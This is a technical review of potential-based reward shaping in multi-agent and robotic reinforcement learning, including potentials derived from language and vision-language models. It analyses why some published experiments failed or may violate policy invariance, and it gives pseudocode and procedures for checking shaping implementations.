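Jitter alone should not favor any action. By the averaging argument in the previous section, random variation that does not depend on the agents' behavior amounts to a fixed average potential plus noise. That noise can still slow learning. Keddouri and colleagues ran the language model at a temperature of 0.1, a low setting that usually makes answers repeatable, but they do not report how far the weights moved, so the size of the noise is unknown.

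Results with VDN, a simpler learner that adds up the agents' values instead of passing them through a mixer, also count against stale rewards as the whole explanation. Keddouri and colleagues kept the rest of the agents' networks, the training length and the shaping system the same. In Simple Spread, VDN reached 80.0 ± 10.9% without shaping, 75.2 ± 10.8% with new weights every episode and 81.6 ± 4.3% with smoothing. The drop of about 5 points with new weights every episode is well within the variation between runs, whereas QMIX lost 59 points. If stale rewards were enough to cause the collapse, VDN's performance should have dropped sharply too. The mixer may amplify errors that have little effect on VDN.

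In SMAC 3m, every completed VDN run won all its battles. In Level-Based Foraging, most of the shaped VDN runs produced no usable result, so Keddouri and colleagues draw no conclusion from them. Without shaping, VDN succeeded in 49.6% of episodes, while QMIX almost never succeeded. Whether a task needs shaping therefore also depends on the learner, which complicates the proposed three classes.

To choose the smoothing factor α, Keddouri and colleagues trained one QMIX run in Simple Spread for each of six values. A larger α makes the weights change faster. The second column, calculated for this report, gives the time the weights take to move 99% of the way to a new, constant answer.

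| α | Episodes to move 99% of the way | Best success | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 459 | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| 0.05 | 90 | 82.0% | 75.0% |
| 0.1 | 44 | 63.5% | 42.0% |
| 0.2 | 21 | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| 0.3 | 13 | 85.5% | 57.5% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 85.0% | 85.0% |

The run with α = 0.5 finished at 85.0% success and the one with α = 0.1 at 42.0%, whereas success should fall steadily as α grows if faster drift does more damage. Smoothing with α = 0.5 is slight, leaving 58% of the standard deviation of independent jitter, yet the agents did about as well as with α = 0.2. Single runs are noisy, as Keddouri and colleagues note, so the sweep cannot establish how fast drift must be to do harm, but it does make it less likely that the speed of drift alone decides the outcome.

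They also report that the shaping reward was only about 5% as large as the task reward, and conclude that it did not overwhelm the task. But a small reward can change decisions if the actions are close in value. In Simple Spread, the best smoothed agents earned about −1.27 in task reward per step, and 5% of that is about 0.06. The mean margin between action values in a saved checkpoint was 0.027, compared with 0.052 in Level-Based Foraging and 0.156 in SMAC 3m. Simple Spread had the smallest margin and was the only one of the three where learning failed. Comparing margins with rewards is rough, because the mixer rescales each agent's values, so the two may not be in the same units.

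A run with new weights every episode and a relabelled buffer would help separate the remaining causes. If success recovered, stale rewards would be the cause; otherwise, the cause would more likely be the moving objective or its interaction with the mixer. Keddouri and colleagues plan two other tests. If their account is right, a larger buffer should make the failure worse, and new weights every 1,000 to 5,000 episodes should give results between those of the frozen and free schedules.

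### Final states in Simple Spread

Keddouri and colleagues do not report whether the potential was zero in the last state of an episode, but another of their experiments gives some evidence. They held a trained policy fixed and computed its shaped return under ten different instructions. The task return was −31.74 each time, and the shaped returns ranged from −31.20 to −30.43, so shaping added between 0.54 and 1.31 per episode.

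If the final potential is set to zero, the total shaping reward can be positive only if the potential was negative for much of the episode, as it could be if the features are, for example, negative distances. But if the features are positive scores for closeness and coverage, as their descriptions suggest, the last state must have kept its potential. An agent could then gain by finishing in a state with a high potential. Every episode in Simple Spread lasts 25 steps, so with γ = 0.99 the final potential would keep 78% of its value after discounting.

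Such a bonus would reward agents for ending near the landmarks, so some of the improvement from 74.4% to 86.7% could come from a changed objective instead of faster learning. The success rate isn't enough to tell whether it did, because it measures how often the agents cover every landmark, whereas the theorem is about the return, which also depends on distances and collisions at every step.

### The failed fine-tuning

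Keddouri and colleagues also tested whether a trained team could adapt to a new instruction. They took a checkpoint that succeeded in 80% of episodes, set the weights for one of three instructions, and trained for 5,000 more episodes. The instructions were to rush to the landmarks, to avoid collisions and to coordinate as a team. Success fell to 0%, 0.5% and 0%, respectively.

They interpret this as the same instability that changing weights cause during training. But the weights stayed fixed during each of these runs, and a fixed potential leaves the best policy unchanged. A critic trained under the old weights would give misleading values at first, but its errors should shrink with further training.

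The coordination instruction put most weight on covering all the landmarks, which is the task itself, and it failed as badly as the others. This suggests that the restart is another possible cause. For instance, a program that resumes with an empty buffer and little exploration may train on too narrow a range of experience. Exploration in these runs started at 10% of actions and fell to 1%. The experiment did not include a run that resumed with the original weights, which would have shown whether the new weights mattered.

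### A potential learned from image comparisons

Müller and Kudenko tested their image-based potential with SAC, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, and relabelled the buffer after every change to the potential. The agent controlled a simulated robot arm in four tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as opening a window, and three from Franka Kitchen, such as opening a microwave. It earned 1 for every step in which the object was in its goal position and 0 otherwise.

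Each update of the potential used 20 new judgments by the vision-language model about which of two images was closer to the goal. A run of a million steps produced about 250 versions of the potential. Müller and Kudenko compared the method with the task reward alone, a hand-designed reward with frequent feedback, and RL-VLM-F. RL-VLM-F learns a reward from the same kind of comparisons, and in this experiment they added that reward directly to the task reward.

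Over five runs per task, agents trained with the learned potential did better than agents trained on the task reward alone in all seven tasks, though only slightly in two. In the button-press and window-open tasks, every run with the learned potential approached the best policy within 200,000 steps. Agents without shaping often never reached the goal. In the button-press task, the learned potential also beat the hand-designed reward. Progress in Franka Kitchen was slower and less reliable.

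The comparison with the task reward alone is flawed because the agents without shaping used a buffer five times as large. RL-VLM-F used the same buffer size as the shaped agents, so it gives a fairer test of the potential form. It did about as well in the window-open and microwave tasks, but it interfered with learning in the button-press, top-burner and light-switch tasks.

The gains depended on how accurate the comparisons were. On sample images, the models' judgments were correct 75.3% of the time for the microwave and 59.4% for the button. They were correct 47.7% of the time for the drawer and 48.5% for the door, slightly below the 49.5% that comes from always choosing the same side. The drawer and the door were the two tasks in which shaping helped only slightly.

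Müller and Kudenko did not test policy invariance directly. In their closest experiment, they replaced the vision-language model with a program that knew the true state and got a chosen share of comparisons wrong. In the door-open task, with 20 runs per setting, agents learned to open the door even when every comparison was wrong. These agents learned more slowly at first than agents without shaping but eventually did better, perhaps because the misleading potential still made them explore more. Shaping clearly sped up learning once 60% of the comparisons were correct.

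Policy invariance predicts this, but the tasks would not reveal a small violation. With γ = 0.99, keeping the door open has a value of nearly 100, while the potential never exceeds 0.9. Each relabelling therefore shifts the correct shaped values by at most 0.9, which is small compared with the value of reaching the goal. Simple Spread is a much harder test because its action values are close together.

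It is also unclear how the experiment treats final states, because its episodes end only at a time limit and the paper does not specify whether the learner bootstraps there.

They did not test the method with the potential frozen partway through training, or with the stored rewards left unchanged. Their experiments therefore show that the whole method works, but not how much the updating and the relabelling each contributed.

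### Is it the updating that helps?

Bahrpeyma recommends that studies of changing rewards include two controls, one with the best available fixed potential and one in which the shaping signal stops adapting. Without them, researchers can't tell whether a gain comes from updating the potential or only from the information it contains. Published comparisons usually vary something other than whether the potential is updated.

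Chen and Schomaker (2025), in *APF+*, train a potential network alongside a deep Q-learning agent in 20 Atari games. The program ranks past episodes by score, treats the best 20% as good and the rest as bad, and samples equally from both groups. If a state appears N_g times in the good sample and N_b times in the bad one, the network learns to output

(N_g − N_b)/(N_g + N_b).

A state that appears 30 times in the good sample and 10 times in the bad one gets a potential of 0.5. As the agent improves, episodes that once ranked among the best drop out of the top 20%. The same state may then appear 10 times in the good sample and 30 times in the bad one, which lowers its potential to −0.5 and makes the shaping discourage visits that it used to encourage.

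The shaped agent beat the unshaped one in 14 of the 20 games. Chen and Schomaker otherwise compared different ways of encoding the game's images. Like Müller and Kudenko, they rely on the 2012 theorem to justify a changing potential. Adamczyk and colleagues used the critic as the potential in their Atari experiments and varied the strength of the shaping.

There is also reason to doubt that later updates to a potential have a lasting effect. Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, trained a reward network every 1,000 steps to rank episodes in the same order as the task reward. They considered using it as a potential but replaced the task reward with it because agents can "learn away" the effect of a potential. Their theorem guarantees the same optimal policies only if actions have predictable outcomes and the learned reward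 ranks all trajectories exactly as the task reward does, and they acknowledge that their experiments did not strictly meet these conditions. SAC agents trained this way learned faster than agents given the original delayed rewards in all six simulated movement tasks.

### A check of invariance that passed too easily

Most of these studies cite policy invariance without checking it, but Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) checked it in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, using a problem with three states in a row. Going forward twice reaches the last state and gives a reward of 1, while each step spent staying in the first state gives a reward of −0.1. With γ = 0.9, they compared all four deterministic policies under four fixed potentials, one of which had values up to 20 times the task reward. The same policy was best under all four potentials.

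However, the last state kept its potential in their calculations. When every state has a potential of 1, they report a shaped value of 0.71 for the first state. This equals 0.9 + 0.81 − 1, where 0.81 is the discounted potential of the last state. With a final potential of zero, the value would be −0.1. None of the four potentials happened to expose the problem, but a final potential of −10 would. Before subtracting the starting potential, going forward would then be worth 0.9 − 8.1 = −7.2 and staying forever would be worth −1, so the best policy would be never to finish.

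Their full system has a further problem, which a test with fixed potentials cannot detect. A language model divides a task into subgoals and sets the potential by scoring the agent's progress towards the current one. Each step's shaping reward uses the same subgoal to score the states before and after the step. When the subgoal changes at a state, the potential added on arriving there is therefore for the old subgoal, while the potential subtracted on leaving is for the new one.

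Suppose the agent picks up a key, which completes a subgoal with a potential of 1, and the next subgoal is to open a door, which starts with a potential of 0. The program adds γ × 1 for the step that picks up the key but subtracts 0 on the next step, so the agent keeps the surplus. It can collect this surplus again if replanning allows it to complete a similar subgoal again. Hounwanou and colleagues overlook this case in their proof. They could correct the formula by using the new subgoal in the arrival potential, which makes each shaping reward γΦ(s',g') − Φ(s,g), where g and g' are the subgoals before and after the step.

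### Stored or relabelled rewards

No controlled comparison of storage policies appears to have come out since Bahrpeyma looked for one in August 2026. Recent systems simply choose one practice or another:

- *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a reward from a language model's preferences and relabels every stored transition whenever the reward model changes.
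- *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) describes an earlier method that keeps its exploration reward out of the buffer and computes it at each learning update.
- *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores the sum of the task reward and a bonus, although the weight of the bonus can shrink during training.

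The example with the shrinking bonus shows how outdated stored rewards can become, although none of these rewards is a potential. In two of its tasks, each update multiplies the bonus's weight by 0.9999995. With one update per step, the weight would fall by about 39% over a run of a million steps. The buffer holds a million transitions, so the oldest stored bonuses would still be in use at the end of the run, at about 1.6 times the size they would have under the current weight.

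The closest controlled study, *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), examines when an agent should discard transitions collected before its environment changed. It separately varies the size of the change, whether old conditions return, the number of recent transitions used for training and the capacity of the buffer. Old data bias what the agent learns, but discarding them leaves fewer samples and therefore more noise. In a simplified model, discarding more old data works better when the change is larger. Keeping old data works better when the change is small, particularly if a cutoff by age would also remove useful transitions.

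The same design could test changing potentials, with relabelling as an additional condition.

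## How can one check whether a training run still has the guarantee?

Even when a proof is correct, a program may not meet its conditions. Bahrpeyma therefore recommends testing for profitable cycles, for non-zero potentials in terminal states and for the effect of misleading guidance, but doesn't give procedures. The procedures and calculations below are worked out here, mostly from the telescoping identity, and appear in order of increasing effort.

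The tests have to run on the actual program, because published pseudocode often leaves out details that matter. Müller and Kudenko bound their potential and set it to zero in terminal states, but their pseudocode uses the raw output of the preference network as the potential. It also stores the shaped reward in the buffer without the task reward needed to recompute it. Their program may handle both correctly, but the pseudocode doesn't show how.

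### Adding up an episode's shaping rewards

With matched versions, the discounted shaping rewards of a T-step episode add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where each potential is the value read on arrival. At a true ending the last potential is zero, so the sum must be −Φ(s₀). This pseudocode checks the sum:

```
phi = potential(s0);  start = phi;  total = 0;  disc = 1
for each step of the episode:
    take the step; get s_next, r_task, r_learner, terminated
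    phi = 0 if terminated else potential(s_next)   # before any update
    log version and value of the potential used at each end
    total = total + disc * (r_learner - r_task)
    disc = disc * gamma                            # the learner's gamma
error = total - (disc * phi - start)
pass if |error| < tolerance
```

Here `r_learner` is the reward that the learner trains on, so the test also catches anything that alters the shaping reward before it reaches the learner. For example, the Atari wrappers that Adamczyk and colleagues used clip each reward to −1, 0 or 1. Their program adds the shaping reward after this step, so the shaping reward isn't clipped. A program that added it before clipping would turn a combined reward of −6 into −1. If the program multiplies all rewards by a constant, the test must first divide `r_learner` by that constant.

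The check passes once and fails three times on the chain of states A, B and G. The agent moves from A to B to G, with γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = 6, so the sum should be −2.

| Program | F, A to B | F, B to G | Discounted sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.4 | −6 | −2 | 0 |
| Reads B again after an update, as 5 | 3.4 | −5 | −1.1 | 0.9 |
| Leaves a potential of 5 at G | 3.4 | −1.5 | 2.05 | 4.05 |
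| Uses γ = 0.99 in F only | 3.94 | −6 | −1.46 | 0.54 |

The last mistake is easy to make with a library that sets the two discount factors separately. In imitation, an open-source library for learning rewards and policies, a ready-made shaped reward network uses a discount factor of 0.99 by default.

The discounted sum can hide errors late in an episode, because at γ = 0.99 it multiplies a mismatch at step 1,000 by about 0.00004. A separate check, without discounting, should therefore confirm from the log that the value subtracted on leaving each state equals the value added on arriving there. The version number must change whenever the weights, the normalization statistics or any other input to the potential changes. A checksum of all of them can serve as the version number.

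To test for profitable cycles, a script can walk the agent back and forth for a few hundred steps and compare the discounted sum of the shaping rewards with the value given by the identity. A positive sum is not enough to show a fault, because a fixed potential can also produce one. With a fixed potential of −10 and γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still earns 0.1 per step, and its discounted sum never exceeds 10. The earlier two-state loop earned 49 where matched versions would give −1, so the test would show an error of 50.

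For an off-policy learner, the program should log both version numbers again when it samples a transition. After full relabelling, all nonterminal potentials in a batch have the same version. If the arrival version is thousands of updates newer than the departure version, the program has relabelled only one end. This test can't show whether mixing stored rewards from many episodes in a batch is harmful, because each episode may pass on its own.

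### Checking time limits separately

The pseudocode sets the potential to zero only at a true ending. Whether that is right at a time limit depends on the learning target, which the test doesn't check. Suppose a time limit stops an episode as the agent arrives in A, where the potential is 2 and the correct shaped value is 7. The arrival should contribute 0.9 × (2 + 7) = 8.1 to the target if the task continues past the limit, as it would without shaping, and nothing if the limit is part of the task.

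| Potential at the cutoff | Critic's value in the target | Contribution | Correct for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Included | 0.9 × (2 + 7) = 8.1 | A task that continues |
| 0 | Left out | 0 | A task that ends at the limit |
| 2 | Left out | 1.8 | Neither |
| 0 | Included | 6.3 | Neither |

The third row is the bias that *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) derives for finite horizons. The fourth row is the agent's penalty for being in a promising state when time runs out.

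*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues for including the critic's value at cutoffs that aren't part of the task, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this standard off-policy practice. But many programs have got it wrong. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022 only one of the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" correctly handled the difference between a true ending and a cutoff. The Gymnasium library now returns a separate flag for each, `terminated` and `truncated`.

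*Gymnasium* (2024) gives the example of an agent driving laps. If the episode terminates after a set number of laps, the agent should plan for that many, but if it is truncated, the agent should learn to drive as if the race went on. When a time limit is part of the task, the Farama Foundation treats it as a termination and recommends adding the remaining time to the observation.

The shaped reward network in the `imitation` library takes a single `done` flag, described as an "End-of-episode (terminal state) indicator". A programmer whose critic bootstraps at time limits should set this flag only at true terminal states.

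### Measuring drift on probe states

The next test measures how far the potential moves while a transition stays in the buffer. The program saves the raw observations of a few hundred states, some from early in training and some from later, and evaluates the potential on them at regular intervals using the current normalizer. For each state, it records the range R, the highest value minus the lowest over one buffer lifetime. Comparing only the first and last values would miss a potential that rose and fell back.

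The critic can change many times while a transition stays in the replay buffer. In the Atari runs of Adamczyk and colleagues, the buffer held 100,000 transitions and the critic was updated every four steps, so the buffer's contents spanned 25,000 updates. Their program computes shaping rewards when it samples transitions, but a program that stored the rewards could mix values from as many versions of the critic.

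Whether R is small enough depends on the action gap. One can estimate the gap from the critic's shaped values, because correct shaping lowers all action values in a state by the same amount. By the worst-case bound for replay, stale rewards can't change the best action if the largest R, multiplied by (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), is below the gap. With γ = 0.99 and a gap of 0.1, R must stay below about 0.0005. If R exceeds the gap, an uneven mix of versions can reverse the order of two actions even when both end the episode. Between these two thresholds, the outcome depends on how the versions mix, and only training runs can determine it.

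States with very small gaps will fail this test first, but choosing the second-best action once in such a state reduces the return very little. The whole distribution of gaps is therefore worth checking, not only the smallest gap.

Two further measurements help locate the cause:

- The average drift over all nonterminal states mainly affects the choice between ending and continuing an episode. The differences between states affect which way the agent goes.
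- Evaluating the old weights with the new normalization statistics shows how much of the drift comes from the normalizer.

The test misses any drift in states unlike the saved ones. A second set of recently visited states helps, as long as the program also keeps the first set for comparison over time.

### Training with a misleading potential

One way to test the shaping code as a whole is to use a deliberately bad potential. The task should be small enough to solve exactly, such as a 7 by 7 grid, with two endings of different value. The potential should be highest around the worse ending and should change on the same schedule as in the real run. If the guarantee holds, the agent may learn more slowly but should end with the same return as an unshaped agent. Comparing returns is better than comparing actions because a grid often has several equally good routes.

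The potential must be large enough that a fault changes the agent's choice, or the faulty program will pass the test. Suppose the worse ending gives an immediate reward of 5 and the route to the better one is worth 9. With γ = 0.9, a missing terminal mask changes the agent's choice only if the network's output is above about 4.4 at the worse ending, assuming it is zero at the better one.

If the agent fails to find the best route, it may simply need more time. Two checks separate slow learning from a changed task:

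- Adding the potential back should recover the original values, so Q(s,a) + Φ(s) should approach Q*(s,a) once the potential settles. This also holds when the critic supplies the potential.
- The agent can start from the right answer, with Q set to Q* − Φ. After a change in the potential it may choose badly for a while, but it should return to the best policy. If it settles on a worse one despite continuing to try every action, the program is training it on a different task.

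Bahrpeyma recommends using a misleading signal to test any method that is claimed to tolerate poor guidance. Passing this test in a small grid doesn't show that a large network will recover from a misleading signal, and a small task may never fill the replay buffer enough to produce stale rewards.

### Comparing full training runs

The test that takes the most compute is to train agents on the real task with the potential either frozen or updated and the shaping rewards either stored or relabelled. All four combinations and an unshaped agent use the same random seeds and equal tuning. The frozen potential can come from the end of an earlier run.

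| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Frozen potential: stored and relabelled rewards differ for the same transition | A bug in storage or relabelling |
| Updated potential: stored rewards do worse than relabelled ones | Stale shaping rewards |
| Relabelled rewards: the updated potential does worse than the frozen one | The critic can't keep up, or the frozen potential is simply better informed |
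| All shaped agents do worse than the unshaped one | An unhelpful potential, or shaping that changes the task |

The first comparison needs no training, because relabelling with the same potential should reproduce every stored reward up to rounding.

All agents should be scored on the task reward alone. The shaped return includes −Φ(s₀), so it changes with the starting state's potential even if the agent behaves as before. Bahrpeyma recommends reporting the task return throughout training and the shaped return separately. Since the theorem ranks policies by discounted return, the evaluation should include discounted return as well as any success rate.

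Detecting small differences takes many runs. Keddouri and colleagues evaluated each checkpoint over 200 episodes without exploration. At a true success rate of 80%, such an estimate has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points from chance alone. Their unshaped Simple Spread runs also varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If two groups of five runs both varied that much, the difference between their averages would have to be about 8 points to be significant at the 5% level. Choosing in advance which checkpoint to compare avoids favoring the method whose results fluctuate most.

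Even a clear gain may not carry over to other tasks. Researchers often create a sparse-reward task by removing frequent rewards from an existing benchmark. Bahrpeyma points out that such a task can keep a smooth structure that a learned potential benefits from, and that a naturally sparse task may lack this structure.

### Freezing the potential for the last phase

A program can restore the conditions of the fixed-potential theorem before training ends, whatever happened earlier:

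1. Save a copy of the potential with its normalization statistics, and stop updating both. If the critic supplies the potential, the copy must be separate from the critic that keeps learning.
2. Freeze the reward scale too, if the program normalizes rewards.
3. Recompute every shaping reward in the buffer with the frozen copy, starting from the raw task rewards and setting terminal potentials to zero. Alternatively, empty the buffer and refill it.
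4. Discard any stored learning targets or multi-step returns that include old shaping rewards.
5. Repeat the logging and probe tests. Sampled batches should now contain one version, and the drift should be exactly zero.

Libraries differ in how they stop updates to the reward statistics. Gymnasium's reward normalizer has a switch for this, as does its observation normalizer. Farama Foundation's *Reward Wrappers* warns that the scale will be wrong if the wrapper is newly created, so a resumed run should load its saved statistics before freezing them. In the imitation library, the normalized reward network updates its statistics by default each time the program requests a processed reward, so the program has to turn updates off in each call.

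From this point on, the agent is learning a task with the same optimal policies as the original. The critic and target network still contain values from earlier potentials, so the phase has to last long enough to correct them. A neural network has no guaranteed rate of correction, but for a table with γ = 0.99, reducing the largest error a hundredfold takes at most about 460 full rounds of updates. If the run copies the critic into the target network every 1,000 steps and the critic fits its targets fully between copies, that is at most about 460,000 steps, or just under 5% of a 10-million-step run.

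Freezing the potential doesn't make the agent explore. By the end of training, the agent may try random actions only 1% or 2% of the time, too rarely to discover a better route. Relabelling has an advantage over emptying the buffer because it keeps old attempts at actions the agent no longer takes.

A fixed potential also does not ensure that a neural network converges, since deep Q-learning can fail without any shaping. The agent may also be unable to recover from a bad earlier policy if its buffer contains little useful experience. Training a new agent from scratch with the frozen potential can help identify the problem. If the new agent succeeds where the old one stays stuck, the old agent's training history is the more likely cause.
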